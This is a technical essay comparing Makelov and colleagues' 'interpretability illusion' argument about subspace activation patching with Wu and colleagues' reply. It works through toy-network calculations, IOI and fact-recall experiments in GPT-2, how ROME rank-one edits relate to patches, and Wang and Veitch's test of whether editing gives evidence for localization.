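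Another possibility is that the MLP layer represents the position in many dimensions and a single direction captures only a fragment of it. Training 100-dimensional subspaces to test this raised the FLDD in the MLP layer to 62% and the interchange accuracy to 13%.

They then split each of the 100 basis vectors into its null-space and row-space parts, and patched the 200-dimensional subspace that all these parts span. This larger subspace contains the original one, but patching it gave an FLDD of only 17% and an accuracy of 2%. Similarly, in the toy network with three hidden units, patching the disconnected and dormant units together changes nothing. If the model really used the original subspace, patching a larger one that contains it should not lose most of the effect.

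The comparison case was a 100-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, split using the weights that one Name Mover head uses to read the stream. After the split, the fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD) went from 190% to 200%, and the accuracy went from 89% to 86%.

In the most striking check, Makelov and colleagues drew random weights and biases for a substitute MLP layer, scaled so that its output was as large as that of layer 8. They kept the real layer in the model, because replacing it with the substitute might have produced nonsense. They trained DAS on the substitute's hidden units, patched the direction it found, and added the resulting change in the substitute's output to the real layer's output. This reduced the model's preference even more than the patch in the real layer did, although they don't report the figure.

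A layer with random weights has learned nothing about names and can only pass on a scrambled form of what the residual stream already contains. The rest of the effect comes from the trained part of the model, where heads in later layers respond to whatever arrives along the direction they read. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction exists more because of where the layer is in the model than because of what the layer computes. Wu and colleagues' reply does not discuss this experiment.

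Makelov and colleagues rely on the whole-layer patch and on Wang and colleagues' analysis of the circuit to determine whether the real layer 8 takes part in the task, because the random layer can't show this.

### A direction the model does seem to use

Makelov and colleagues don't reject DAS. They argue that the direction it learned in the residual stream represents the position signal the model uses, and they support this with evidence other than the patch's effect.

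The main evidence is a second direction, which Makelov and colleagues derived from the known circuit. The three most important Name Mover heads, in layers 9 and 10, determine the answer by attending more to one name than to the other. The researchers computed the gradient of this difference in attention with respect to the residual stream after layer 8. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the stream shifts the heads' attention most. They averaged it over many prompts and the three heads.

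The cosine similarity between this gradient direction and the DAS direction was 0.78, where 1 means identical. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space would typically score about 0.03. Patching the gradient direction gave an FLDD of 111.5% and an interchange accuracy of 45.1%, so it reproduces much of the learned direction's effect. DAS used only the model's final predictions, and the gradient used only the attention of three heads, so the two methods would be very unlikely to agree this closely on a direction unrelated to the signal.

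They also checked which parts of the model read the direction and which write to it. No direction in the residual stream after layer 8 is in the null space of everything that follows, so the MLP test has no strict counterpart there, and they used the three Name Mover heads instead. To compute where to attend, these heads read 192 of the stream's 768 dimensions. The part of the learned direction within those dimensions had 91% of its full length, compared with about half for a random direction. Patching that part alone gave an FLDD of 127.5%, not far below the 140.7% from patching the whole direction.

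The researchers measured how far the outputs of heads and MLP layers extend along the learned direction. In ordinary runs, only the S-Inhibition heads' outputs depended on the order of the names, and MLP layer 8 wrote almost no information about the order along this direction. After a patch along the MLP direction, it did. The MLP patch therefore seems to work by adding a signal to the same direction in the residual stream that the S-Inhibition heads normally use. This is fairly direct evidence that the patch activates a normally inactive pathway.

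The learned direction also has a larger effect than replacing the whole residual stream, which these checks do not explain.

Makelov and colleagues recommend applying DAS to the residual stream rather than inside a component. Everything that earlier layers contribute at a token has to pass through the stream, so no signal at that token can bypass the patch. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and gives it as one reason to trust its patching results in language models. Another reason it gives is that its method searches for subspaces that are nearly independent of one another, not for a large effect on the output.

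### Changing a fact with one direction

Makelov and colleagues tested whether the same effect occurs when GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They took the first 1,000 records of CounterFact, kept the facts that the model recalled correctly, and formed 40 pairs from these, five for each of eight relations. A pair might be the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum.

For each pair, they patched from the last token of one subject's name to the last token of the other's, aiming to make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", for example. They learned a separate direction for each pair and each MLP layer tested by maximizing the logit of the new answer relative to the old one. To save computation, they optimized a single unit vector instead of a full rotation matrix.

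They compared three patches in MLP layers throughout the model:

- **The learned direction** had a strong effect and often changed the answer to that of the other fact.
- **Its row-space part alone** no longer had this effect.
- **The whole hidden activation of the MLP layer** had a negligible effect on the difference between the two answers' logits.

The pattern is the same as in the IOI task but stronger, because the learned directions changed the model's answers instead of only lowering its confidence. The null-space part of the direction also had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the difference between the two subjects' activations. Since the row-space part is at right angles to the null-space part, its similarity to this difference can be at most about 0.44. The two subjects therefore differ mainly along the part of the direction that has no effect by itself.

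Wu and colleagues say they would not endorse this design. They argue that a direction trained on one pair of facts may correspond to the trivial hypothesis that the model returns whatever answer belongs to the source prompt. Many directions could satisfy this without representing anything about landmarks or cities. They also object that Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated each direction on the same pair. DAS has learned parameters, so researchers should train it on many examples and test it on others. Wu and colleagues expect that these directions would not work for other facts.

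This criticism is right about what the directions can represent. One pair of facts is not enough to show that DAS has found where GPT-2 XL stores the locations of landmarks. For a single pair, some direction is almost guaranteed to have a larger effect than patching the whole layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz's formula for the largest possible effect implies this, to first order, whenever the output responds to the layer and the two activations differ, unless their difference lies exactly along the gradient. The experiment's new finding is that the effect is often large enough to change the answer.

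However, Makelov and colleagues' argument does not require the directions to generalize. A direction that works for only one fact is enough to show that a patch can change a recalled fact without revealing where the model stores it. Editing methods such as ROME are also meant to change a single fact, so Makelov and colleagues use these patches to explain why edits succeed in so many layers.

It is less clear that the patched layers have no role in recalling the facts. In the IOI task, an independent analysis had already found that MLP layer 8 contributes little. But in factual recall, Meng and colleagues' traces indicated that the middle MLP layers were important, though only when several were restored together. Patching one whole layer in GPT-2 XL could therefore have a negligible effect even if each layer contributes a little to recall. The fact that the effect disappears without the null-space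 part is better evidence for a spurious pathway, because it does not depend on whether the layer normally contributes to recall.

The two experiments therefore have different weaknesses. The IOI direction works for names and sentences outside the DAS training data, but it seldom changes the answer. The fact directions often change the answer, but Makelov and colleagues evaluated each one on the same pair they had optimized it for.

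### Wu and colleagues repeat the IOI experiment

Wu and colleagues ran DAS on the IOI task with the same model and with prompts from Makelov and colleagues' published code. They trained each single direction on 200 pairs of prompts from two of the three templates and tested it on the third. In each layer, they tried seven kinds of location at the last token, from the layer's input to its output, and measured interchange accuracy.

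Their results for layer 8 are close to the original ones:

| Location of the learned direction | Makelov and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units of MLP layer 8 | 4.2% | about 4% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 74.8% | about 70% |

They also traced where the position signal enters the residual stream. Interchange accuracy was about 11% at the input to layer 8, about 48% at the output of that layer's attention heads, and about 69% in the residual stream at the end of the layer. It was 0% at the inputs and outputs of the MLPs in every layer. This fits Wang and colleagues' account, in which attention heads in layers 7 and 8 supply the signal.

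The model also seems to distribute the position information across many heads, as Wu and colleagues conclude. When they applied DAS to all but one of the heads in layer 8, accuracy fell most if the omitted head was head 6 or head 10. But a direction learned from those two heads alone scored below 20%.

They infer from the 4% result that the MLP's hidden units carry hardly any information about the names' positions. But interchange accuracy doesn't measure how much information the units carry, because information can be present without affecting the answer. The hidden units do distinguish between the two name orders, mostly in the null space, as Makelov and colleagues' plots show, and the patch works because of that information.

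The two teams mostly agree on what they both measured. Both find the position signal in the residual stream after layer 8, attribute it to attention heads, and find that patching a direction in the MLP layer rarely changes the answer. Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper, which includes the experiments on both IOI and factual recall.

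Wu and colleagues confirmed that the patch rarely changes the model's answer, but they did not test the most contested part of the original result, which is the loss of confidence and its dependence on the null space. They did not report FLDD, so they have no figure to compare with the original 46.7%, and they did not compare the learned MLP direction with its row-space part.

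## Is it right to call the effect an illusion?

The patch does change the output, so "illusion" can describe only the conclusion a researcher draws from that change. Wu and colleagues reject the word altogether. They argue that a direction can lie partly in the null space and still be a good explanation of what a network does, so the test that Makelov and colleagues use to detect illusions can also reject good explanations. Wu and colleagues' main premises are sound, but the calculation meant to prove their point uses a vector of the wrong length. A deeper disagreement remains about whether attention heads and MLP layers are the right units for describing a model.

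### Why a good direction may lie partly in the null space

The test in dispute splits a learned direction into a null-space part and a row-space part, v = vₙ + vᵣ, and repeats the patch with the row-space part alone. If most of the effect disappears, Makelov and colleagues take this as evidence of an illusion. Writing Δ for the source activation minus the base activation b, Wu and colleagues expand the MLP layer's output after a patch along v into

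W_out b + (vₙ·Δ) W_out vᵣ + (vᵣ·Δ) W_out vᵣ.

A patch along vᵣ alone gives only the first and last terms, so the test removes the middle term. That term is the difference between the two runs along the null-space part, vₙ, multiplied by the effect of the row-space part, vᵣ, on the output. It is therefore zero only if the runs agree along vₙ or vᵣ has no effect.

The argument against the test then goes as follows:

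1. The activations that real inputs produce fill only part of the activation space. Wu and colleagues call this part the *data-induced submanifold*. In the toy network with three hidden units, it is the line of points (x, 0, x).
2. The earlier weights determine where this set lies, while the later weights determine the null space. Nothing forces the two to be at right angles, so activations will normally vary along null directions.
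3. Anyone who wants to know how a network computes should study the variation that occurs in its activations. A direction that follows this variation will usually have a null-space part.
4. The test discards that part, so it can reject a direction that represents the network faithfully.

Wu and colleagues therefore see the presence of such directions in MLP layers as "not an 'illusion' in any useful sense". Researchers have known since the 1980s that networks can spread a concept over many units, and DAS exists to find such patterns. Wu and colleagues also worry that requiring every explanation to stay out of the null space would exclude many of these patterns.

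The first two steps are hard to dispute. Makelov and colleagues need the second one themselves, because their disconnected direction has to vary with the input. However, Wu and colleagues also claim that interchange interventions stay on the data-induced submanifold by construction. This is not true of subspace patches, which combine projections from different ordinary runs and can produce hidden values that no input produces. In the toy network, patching unit 3 from a source input of 5 into a base input of 1 gives the hidden values (1, 0, 5). Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead gives (3, 2, 1). No input produces either set of values.

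### The calculation on the toy network

To prove the fourth step, Wu and colleagues apply the test to unit 3, which Makelov and colleagues present as the network's real pathway. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), and the direction (0, 0, 1) splits into

vₙ = (0, −0.4, 0.8) and vᵣ = (0, 0.4, 0.2).

For a source input of 5 and a base input of 1, Δ is (4, 0, 4). Patching along vᵣ works like this:

1. The product of vᵣ and Δ is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8.
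2. Adding 0.8 times vᵣ to the base activation (1, 0, 1) gives (1, 0.32, 1.16).
3. The output is 2 × 0.32 + 1.16 = 1.8.

Patching unit 3 itself gives 5. The full patch raises the output by 4 and the row-space patch by 0.8, or 20% as much. Wu and colleagues conclude that the test would classify the network's real pathway as an illusion.

The first step is mistaken because the formula for a one-direction patch requires a vector of length 1, and vᵣ has a length of about 0.45. The formula uses the vector twice, once to measure the difference between the runs and once to move the activation, so the effect scales with the square of the vector's length. The square of 0.45 is about 0.2, which accounts for the entire 20%.

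Scaled to length 1, the row-space part is (0, 0.89, 0.45). Its dot product with Δ is 1.79, so the patched hidden values are (1, 1.6, 1.8). The output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so none of the effect is lost.

The same happens for any starting direction that affects the output. The network has a single output, so its row space is the line through (0, 2, 1). The row-space part of every starting direction lies on that line, and patching along the line always has the same effect as patching the whole hidden layer. The table compares unit 3 with two other directions, the one along which the activations vary and the one that Makelov and colleagues call illusory.

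| Direction | Output, full patch | Output, row part left short | Output, row part at length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1)/√2, the natural variation | 5 | 1.4 | 5 |
| (0, 0, 1), unit 3 | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2, the "illusory" direction | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

If the vectors are left shorter than length 1, the illusory direction keeps the most of its effect and the natural variation keeps the least. A test that ranked directions in this order would be useless. At length 1, however, the test rejects neither unit 3 nor the illusory direction.

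Makelov and colleagues do not appear to have left the vectors shorter than length 1. Their preprint describes patching along the subspace that the row-space part spans, and a subspace has no length. A footnote in Wu and colleagues' reply also states that Makelov and colleagues' released code rescales both parts to length 1. This rescaling makes the illusory effect smaller, not larger as Wu and colleagues say, because it raises the output of the row-space patch from 1.8 to 5 and so reduces the gap between it and the full patch from 3.2 to 0.

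The mistake may come from putting the rescaled vectors into the formula for the middle term, which would give 8 instead of 3.2. That formula assumes the two parts add up to v, which they no longer do after rescaling.

In any case, the toy network is poorly suited to the test, at least when the test is applied to all three units together. Makelov and colleagues designed the test for the hidden units of an MLP layer, and only units 1 and 2 represent such units. If we apply the test to those two alone, the output weights are (0, 2) and the row space is unit 2. Patching unit 2 leaves the output at 1, while the patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises it to 5. The test now identifies this direction as illusory, and it does not apply to unit 3.

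### What the test measures in a real MLP layer

In GPT-2 small, the down-projection turns 3,072 hidden units into 768 outputs, so its row space has 768 dimensions. The row-space part of a learned direction is only one direction in that space. Patching along it is therefore different from patching the whole layer, and the test result depends on which direction DAS found. In the toy network, the result doesn't depend on the direction when all three units count as one layer.

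A little algebra shows what it detects. Let n and r be vectors of length 1 in the null space and row space, and let v = pn + qr. If the source and base runs differ by δₙ along n and by δᵣ along r, patching v moves the activation along r by

q(pδₙ + qδᵣ),

while patching r alone moves it by δᵣ. Since p² + q² = 1, the two movements are equal when

δₙ / δᵣ = p / q.

A direction therefore passes the test if the activations vary along its two parts in the same proportion as the direction combines them. Having a null-space part doesn't by itself make a direction fail. If a network represents a feature along v, and the two runs differ only in that feature, Δ points along v and the proportions match. The third step of Wu and colleagues' argument is correct, but the fourth doesn't follow from it when the vectors have the right length.

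For the direction that Makelov and colleagues found in MLP layer 8, p is about 0.65 and q about 0.75, so the variation along n should be about 0.9 times the variation along r, but the estimate from their patching results is about six times. DAS combined the two parts in a proportion that doesn't match how the activations vary, and the patch pushes the activation along r much further than the model does by itself.

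Makelov and colleagues also classify some directions with a null-space part as faithful. One is their residual-stream direction. The part of it that the three main Name Mover heads can't read has a length of about 0.41, and patching that part alone reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 13.9%.

A failed test doesn't show that the effect is entirely an illusion. Suppose a model uses r, but DAS adds an equal amount of a null direction that varies three times as much. The patch then moves the activation along r by ½(3 + 1) = 2 times the natural difference. Removing the null-space part would halve this movement, so the test would show only that the patch exaggerates the role of r. Makelov and colleagues need the other evidence, such as the whole-layer patch, to argue that MLP layer 8 has no real role.

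Wu and colleagues also say that the same situations arise in ordinary activation patching, without any learned directions. They are right, although unit 3 is not an example. The earlier toy layer with output weights (3, 4) is one, since patching a single hidden unit there changed the output and patching the whole layer did not. A researcher who patches individual neurons can therefore run into the same problem, but it is more likely with DAS because DAS searches for directions with a large effect.

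### Which axes are the real ones?

The reply's position had support beyond the calculation. Both teams noticed that the difference between the real pathway and the dormant one depends on the choice of axes for the hidden space.

Makelov and colleagues rotate the toy network's hidden space so that the illusory direction becomes one of the axes. The table shows what each new axis does.

| New axis | Value for input x | Output weight |
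|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 0.71x | 1.41 |
| (−1, 1, −2)/√6 | −1.22x | 0 |
| (−1, 1, 1)/√3 | 0 | 1.73 |

The first axis now carries the input to the output, since 0.71 × 1.41 = 1. The second varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, and the third has the largest output weight but is always 0. These are the roles that units 3, 1 and 2 had before, respectively. Unit 3 is a mixture of the disconnected second axis and the dormant third axis, with weights of −0.82 and 0.58. Someone who started with these axes would call the first axis the real pathway and unit 3 the illusion.

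Makelov and colleagues rely on the boundary between an MLP layer and the residual stream to rule out such a rotation in a real transformer. They write that calling the MLP subspace illusory is "much more tenuous" if researchers may mix components freely.

Wu and colleagues use a different rotation, which leaves unit 3 alone and replaces units 1 and 2 with (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (−1, 1, 0)/√2. The network's computation then becomes

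x − x + x = x.

The first new axis contributes x, the second contributes −x, and unit 3 contributes x. Patching from input 5 into input 1 gives 5 along the first axis, −3 along the second, and 5 along unit 3. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network copies its input in two different ways, and that a researcher could correctly align the variable "input" with either the first axis or unit 3.

This rotation stays inside the part of the network that stands for the MLP layer, so the defence about mixing components doesn't work against it. After the rotation, units 1 and 2 contain two signals that always cancel. Makelov and colleagues have to argue instead that such a pair is not a plausible account of what the layer does.

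Causal abstraction, the framework behind DAS, doesn't settle which of the two accounts is right without more evidence. It tests whether a simple causal model predicts how a network responds to a set of interventions, and several models may do so equally well. Wu and colleagues point out that further interventions can separate some of the candidates. For example, patching unit 2 in the original network changes nothing, while patching along the second rotated axis changes the output to −3. But they expect that complex networks will still have several correct abstractions, especially if the causal model is simple. The hypothesis here, that the network copies its input through unit 3, is about as simple as such a hypothesis can be.

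Rotating the axes inside an MLP layer does not change the result of the row-space test, because the null space of W_out is the same set of vectors in any coordinates. The result does depend on where a researcher draws the boundary of the component. In the toy example, the illusory direction passes if the component includes all three units but fails if it leaves out unit 3. Similarly, one could treat MLP layer 8 and the S-Inhibition heads as a single component. That component normally writes the position signal, so a patch that made it write the opposite signal would look much less strange.

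Makelov and colleagues defend the usual boundaries between components by citing earlier research. Tasks that rearrange information from the prompt, such as IOI, mostly depend on attention heads, while MLP layers have a larger role in recalling facts and common word pairs. Since heads and MLP layers seem to do different work, explanations that mix them are likely to be more complicated and less principled. This is a reasonable working assumption, but the evidence covers a limited number of tasks, and much of it comes from experiments that already treated heads and MLP layers as units.

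The architecture gives a further reason. An MLP layer has its own weights and adds its output to the stream separately. In the toy network, patching unit 3 makes units 2 and 3 contribute 0 and 5 to the output, and each of these contributions occurs in some ordinary run. The illusory patch makes them contribute 4 and 1, although unit 2 never contributes anything in an ordinary run. The total is the same in both cases, so researchers who want to know which part of a network produces the output need to look at the separate contributions.

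### Makelov and colleagues' reasons for the word

Makelov and colleagues take the term "interpretability illusion" from Bolukbasi and colleagues, who used it in 2021 after finding that the inputs that most strongly activate a neuron in BERT, an older language model, can suggest different meanings in different datasets. Makelov and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues, who found that some popular methods for highlighting the important pixels in an image gave similar results whether or not the network had been trained. In both cases the measurements were real, but researchers drew the wrong conclusions from them.

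They concede that calling the effect "illusory" implies a true explanation to compare it with, and that nobody has a good definition of such an explanation. They also see no general reason to trust patching a whole component more than patching a subspace. So either MLP layer 8 has no meaningful role in the IOI task, or it contains subspaces that carry the position signal but cancel each other out. They give three reasons for preferring the first account.

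Their first reason is the experiment with random weights, in which DAS found an even more effective direction. If a method succeeds in a layer that has learned nothing, its success in the real layer is not evidence about what that layer has learned. Adebayo and colleagues applied the same reasoning to image methods. This reasoning does not require a definition of the true explanation, and it is enough to undermine the claim that layer 8 *computes* the position of the names, but not the weaker claim that the layer's hidden units contain information about the position, which both accounts allow.

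The second argument is that strong signals that cancel almost exactly are unlikely to be common. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have found partial cancellation between whole components, such as attention heads that work against the answer other heads promote. But this argument is weaker than it looks. If a layer has a disconnected direction and a dormant one, patches along their sum and their difference must, arithmetically, have opposite effects. Cancelling pairs must then be as common as that combination of directions, which Makelov and colleagues expect to find in nearly every idle MLP layer. It would be improbable for training to produce two strong, useful signals that happen to cancel, but the random layer shows that cancelling pairs can exist without such training.

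The third reason is that the circuits behind particular tasks seem to be sparse. If every direction that works when patched were real, every MLP layer between two communicating components would probably take part in the task. Makelov and colleagues consider this very unlikely, so they conclude that at least some of the directions are illusory. This argument can't show which ones. Its evidence for sparsity also comes from patching whole components, so it will be less convincing to someone who doubts that whole components are the right units.

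Wu and colleagues would see a well-supported example of the effect as "interesting evidence of latent causal structure". This fits most of what Makelov and colleagues say, since they agree that MLP layer 8 can write the position signal. A researcher looking for ways to steer the model would count the learned MLP direction as a discovery. But a researcher who cites it as evidence that the model gets the names' positions from layer 8 would be wrong about how the model solves the task. "Illusion" is a fair word for that mistake, provided one accepts the layer as a unit, but it is misleading for the direction itself, which has exactly the effect that the patch reveals.

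Wu and colleagues' own standard supports this conclusion. They say that anyone studying how a network computes should be interested in the variation that inputs produce. Inputs produce little variation along the row-space part of the MLP direction, and the patch adds much more.

### One author on both sides

Atticus Geiger, who led the work on DAS, co-authored both the ICLR 2024 version of the original paper, which has "interpretability illusion" in its title, and the reply, which rejects the term. Neither paper explains this. The November 2023 preprint lists only Makelov, Lange and Nanda as authors, and in it they thank Geiger for helping to write parts of the paper and for "thoughtful pushback on framing and narrative". Wu, Geiger, Huang, Arora, Icard, Potts and Goodman, who wrote the reply, thank Makelov, Lange and Nanda for comments on a draft.

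One might expect the version that Geiger co-wrote to be milder, but in several places the conference version is more forceful than the preprint:

| Subject | Preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| What a subspace patch can do to a variable | "create" it | "fabricate" it |
| The result for the MLP direction | the experiments "confirm" the mechanism | they "exhaustively confirm" it |
| Rank-one edits and stored facts | edits can work "without necessarily relying" on the fact being there | "without relying" on it |

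Other changes narrow the criticism. The preprint contrasts creating a variable with finding one that the model uses. The conference version changes this to "robustly" finding one that the model uses "in a wide range of contexts", and adds the remark about overfitting small datasets. Both changes bring the paper closer to the reply, in which Wu and colleagues blame the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The conference abstract attributes the problem to "naïve approaches" to subspace interventions, though the preprint's introduction had already used the word "naïve".

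The most important difference is that the conference version closes with a much shorter discussion, which omits the preprint's long discussion of why the effect should count as an illusion. The cuts include the admission that a true explanation is hard to define, the two competing accounts of MLP layer 8, and the defence of heads and MLP layers as units. The conference version also moves the toy network to an appendix, where it says that unit 3 obviously carries the signal but does not repeat the preprint's concession that a rotation would reverse the roles. Lack of space may explain the cuts, but a reader of the conference version alone would not learn that the preprint had already conceded much of what the reply says about changing the axes.

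The conference version states the hypothesis behind the test more precisely. It claims that for some trained language models and pairs of input distributions, there are single directions in the hidden units of MLP layers where patching along the direction strongly shifts the model from one expected answer to the other, but patching only its row-space part shifts the model much less. The claim that such directions exist doesn't imply that every direction with a null-space part is illusory, which is the view that the reply's calculation was meant to refute.

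The conference version does not cite the reply, and Makelov, Lange and Nanda do not appear to have published an answer since, so neither side seems to have corrected the mistake about the vector's length. Nanda and Geiger have worked together again, as two of the many co-authors of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

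## What does a successful edit show about where a fact is stored?

By itself, a successful edit shows that a change at one place can produce the new answer, but not that the model stored the old answer there. Hase and colleagues found that ROME rewrote facts in GPT-J almost equally well at eight of the nine layers they tried, including layers where tracing found little. They suggest that an edit can override what other layers contribute. Makelov and colleagues suggest that an edit can open a route through a layer that had no part in recalling the fact. The two explanations address different parts of the result and are compatible.

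### Overriding what other layers contribute

Hase and colleagues propose that an edit to one layer can outweigh the contributions of five or ten other layers to the residual stream, whether the edited layer comes before or after them. They summarize this as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

They also point out that arbitrarily rearranging a transformer's layers does great damage, because later layers depend on the right information from earlier ones. The layer where a fact enters the stream should therefore matter, yet ROME can insert one at almost any layer. They leave explaining this discrepancy to future work.

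The difficulty seems less serious for ROME than for rearranged layers. A moved layer still produces the kind of output it was trained to produce in its old position. ROME searches for a new value by gradient descent with all the later layers in place, so it can fit the value to whatever those layers respond to. The search needs only one vector that works, so it should fail only where nothing later can pass the new answer on, as at GPT-J's last layer.

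Unlike the override hypothesis, Makelov and colleagues' account explains how a layer that had no role in recalling a fact can detect the subject and respond only to it.

### A rank-one edit compared with a patch

Makelov and colleagues write the edited down-projection as W_out + abᵀ. If x is the vector of hidden units, the edit adds

(b·x)a

to the MLP layer's output. The vector a is the difference between the new value and the layer's old output for the subject, so it determines what the edit writes. The vector b determines when the edit writes it. For the subject's key, b·x equals 1. Makelov and colleagues prove that, of all the vectors with this property, ROME's formula picks the one for which b·x varies least on other text, if the activations follow a normal distribution with mean zero.

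Such an edit can succeed even in a layer that stores nothing relevant, as the toy MLP layer from the first section shows. Its down-projection is (3, 4). The hidden activations are (10, 5) for the Eiffel Tower and (2, 11) for the Colosseum, and the output is 50 for both, so the layer's output doesn't distinguish them. Suppose we want 75 for the Colosseum and no change for the Eiffel Tower. If we estimate ROME's matrix C from these two activations, its formula gives a = 25 and b = (−0.05, 0.1), so b·x is 1 for the Colosseum and 0 for the Eiffel Tower. Adding ab to the weights gives (1.75, 6.5), and the outputs become 75 for the Colosseum and 50 for the Eiffel Tower.

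The edit can affect the landmarks differently because they differ in the null space of the old matrix. Their projections onto the row space are equal, so if b had no null-space component, the edit would have changed both outputs by the same amount.

A patch along a direction v works in a similar way. With a source activation s, it adds

(v·s − v·x)W_out v.

Like the edit, a subspace patch measures the activation x along one direction and adds a multiple of a fixed vector. But a patch uses the same vector v for both steps, and v must have length 1, which limits how much the patch can add. Makelov and colleagues found that this limit prevents ordinary patches from reproducing ROME edits, so they used a related intervention that lets v have any length and replaces x with x − (v·x)v. This adds −(v·x)W_out v to the output, exactly as a rank-one edit that replaces W_out with W_out − W_out vvᵀ would.

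For each ROME edit, they looked for the v whose intervention writes along a and differs as little as possible from the edit on average. It has the form

v = αW_out⁺a + u,

where α is a positive number, W_out⁺ is again the pseudoinverse, and u lies in the null space. The first term can write the new answer. The second has no effect on the output by itself, so the researchers were free to choose it to make v·x follow −(b·x)/α as closely as possible. This is the same combination of a direction that can move the output and one that distinguishes the inputs as in a misleading patch.

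### How closely the two match

Makelov and colleagues made this comparison in GPT-2 XL, using their 40 pairs of facts from CounterFact. Each edit gave one fact in a pair the answer of the other. In layers 20 to 35, the edit and the intervention were very similar by all three of their measures:

- the rewrite score;
- the cosine similarity between v and b;
- the total variance each added to the layer's output, which estimates how much it disturbs the model in general.

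When they removed the null-space part of v, every rewrite score fell below 0.001.

That figure is weaker evidence about ROME than it looks. The requirement to write along a fixes the direction of the row-space part of v, so only the null-space part can adapt to the subject. Removing the null-space part therefore removes nearly everything in v that is specific to the subject. ROME's b is not constrained in this way, and its row-space part alone might be used to identify many subjects, since the row space can have a quarter as many dimensions as the hidden space. A more direct test, which Makelov and colleagues do not report, would remove the null-space part of b from the ROME edit and check whether the edit still works. The close alignment between v and b is indirect evidence that ROME's edits also rely on the null space.

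They also show that a patch can be converted into a rank-one edit. A patch adds some vector to the MLP layer's output at one token. If a is that vector and b is any vector for which b·x is 1 at that token, the resulting rank-one edit has the same effect there. The edit stays in the weights and acts at every token, so it might have behaved differently overall, but in tests on the fact pairs the differences in the model's answers were negligible.

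Makelov and colleagues expect such patches to exist in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components. If they are right, each of those layers also allows a rank-one edit, whether or not it helped recall the original fact.

### A fault in the inference, not in the edit

Researchers use patches to learn what a model does without intervention, so a patch that works by activating a dormant route misleads them. An edit is meant to change the model, so Makelov and colleagues don't object if it uses a dormant route. In their view, the illusion is concluding from ROME's success that the edited layer had stored the fact.

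Their evidence covers only part of what needs explaining. The close match begins at layer 20 of GPT-2 XL, but ROME edits layer 18 of that model by default. Most of Hase and colleagues' results come from GPT-J, where edits to the first layer also succeeded. The account also doesn't explain why the new signal prevails over what the other layers still contribute, so it needs something like the override hypothesis.

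Makelov and colleagues also point out that they judged the interventions only by rewrite score and added variance. They didn't check whether other facts that depend on the edited one changed accordingly.

### Does an edit change a fact or a name?

The term (b·x)a suggests why such consequences may not follow. The edit acts when the hidden units resemble the subject's key, which ROME computes from the subject's name. Early informal tests on GPT-2 fit this. After an edit that changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, the model answered "English" when the prompt named her but still answered "French" when the prompt described her through one of her films.

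An edit can also affect names it wasn't meant for. Changing what "cheese" is made from had no effect on prompts about "fromage", but it lowered the probability of "milk" for several kinds of cheese and changed the answer for some prompts. Editing "cheddar" also affected the other cheeses, although nothing about gouda follows from a change to cheddar. The edits seem to spread to names with similar activations, whether or not the change logically applies to them. These tests covered only a few examples, and the results depended on the wording.

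If ROME had replaced the model's only record of Darrieux's mother tongue, a description that led the model to her should also have produced the new answer. Evidently the old answer was still stored somewhere in the model, or the model could reach it by another route. Makelov and colleagues cite two 2023 studies, one by Cohen and colleagues and one by Zhong and colleagues, in which edits often failed to change facts that logically depend on the edited one.

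### Comparing chosen places with random ones

The strength of a successful edit as evidence that a layer stores a fact depends on how often the same edit would succeed at other layers. Suppose an edit works 99% of the time at the layer that stores the fact and 96% of the time at other layers, figures close to ROME's average rewrite scores in GPT-J. A success then multiplies the odds that the edited layer stores the fact by only 0.99/0.96, or about 1.03, which is hardly any evidence.

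Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, compared edits at chosen and random places for a different kind of behaviour, answering truthfully. They began with an existing method called inference-time intervention (ITI), which they applied to Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads:

1. Train a probe on each head's output to distinguish truthful answers from false ones, and keep the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.
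2. For each of these heads, compute the difference between its average output on truthful answers and on false ones.
3. Add a multiple of this difference to the head's output while the model writes its answers.

They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that common misconceptions may lead people to answer wrongly. Language models trained as judges rated the answers for truthfulness and informativeness, and the main score was the product of the two ratings. Editing the 16 chosen heads worked much better than editing any of 16 sets of random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing random heads often had no noticeable effect.

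This may not show that the chosen heads represent truthfulness, because the first two steps use the same activations. If a head's probe is inaccurate, the direction computed there may be mostly noise, and the edit may fail even though a better one would work. Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best possible edit at each location.

They paired truthful answers with false ones and trained the model to favour the truthful answer in each pair, using IPO, an objective developed for aligning models with human preferences. The training could only add a rank-one matrix to the weights that combine the heads' outputs in each layer. If o is the list of all the heads' outputs in a layer and W the matrix that combines them, the edit adds

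(p·o)Wq

to the residual stream, where training determines p and q. To confine the edit to certain heads, they set q to zero for all the others. The added term has the same form as ROME's (b·x)a.

With these edits, the 16 heads chosen by probing did about as well as training with no restriction on heads, and the random sets often did just as well. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five matched the unrestricted training, although none of the five had an accurate probe.

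The single-head result largely accounts for the result with 16 heads. If 5 heads in 24 are good enough alone, a random set of 16 will contain at least one such head about 98% of the time. The other 19 heads did not match the unrestricted training, so location does make some difference, but probing didn't find the heads that work.

As described, the experiment also confines the edit only partly. It restricts q, which determines what the edit writes, but not p, which sets the edit's strength. The strength of an edit at one random head can therefore depend on information from all 32 heads in its layer. A constant strength, which Wang and Veitch mention as an alternative, would make the test stricter.

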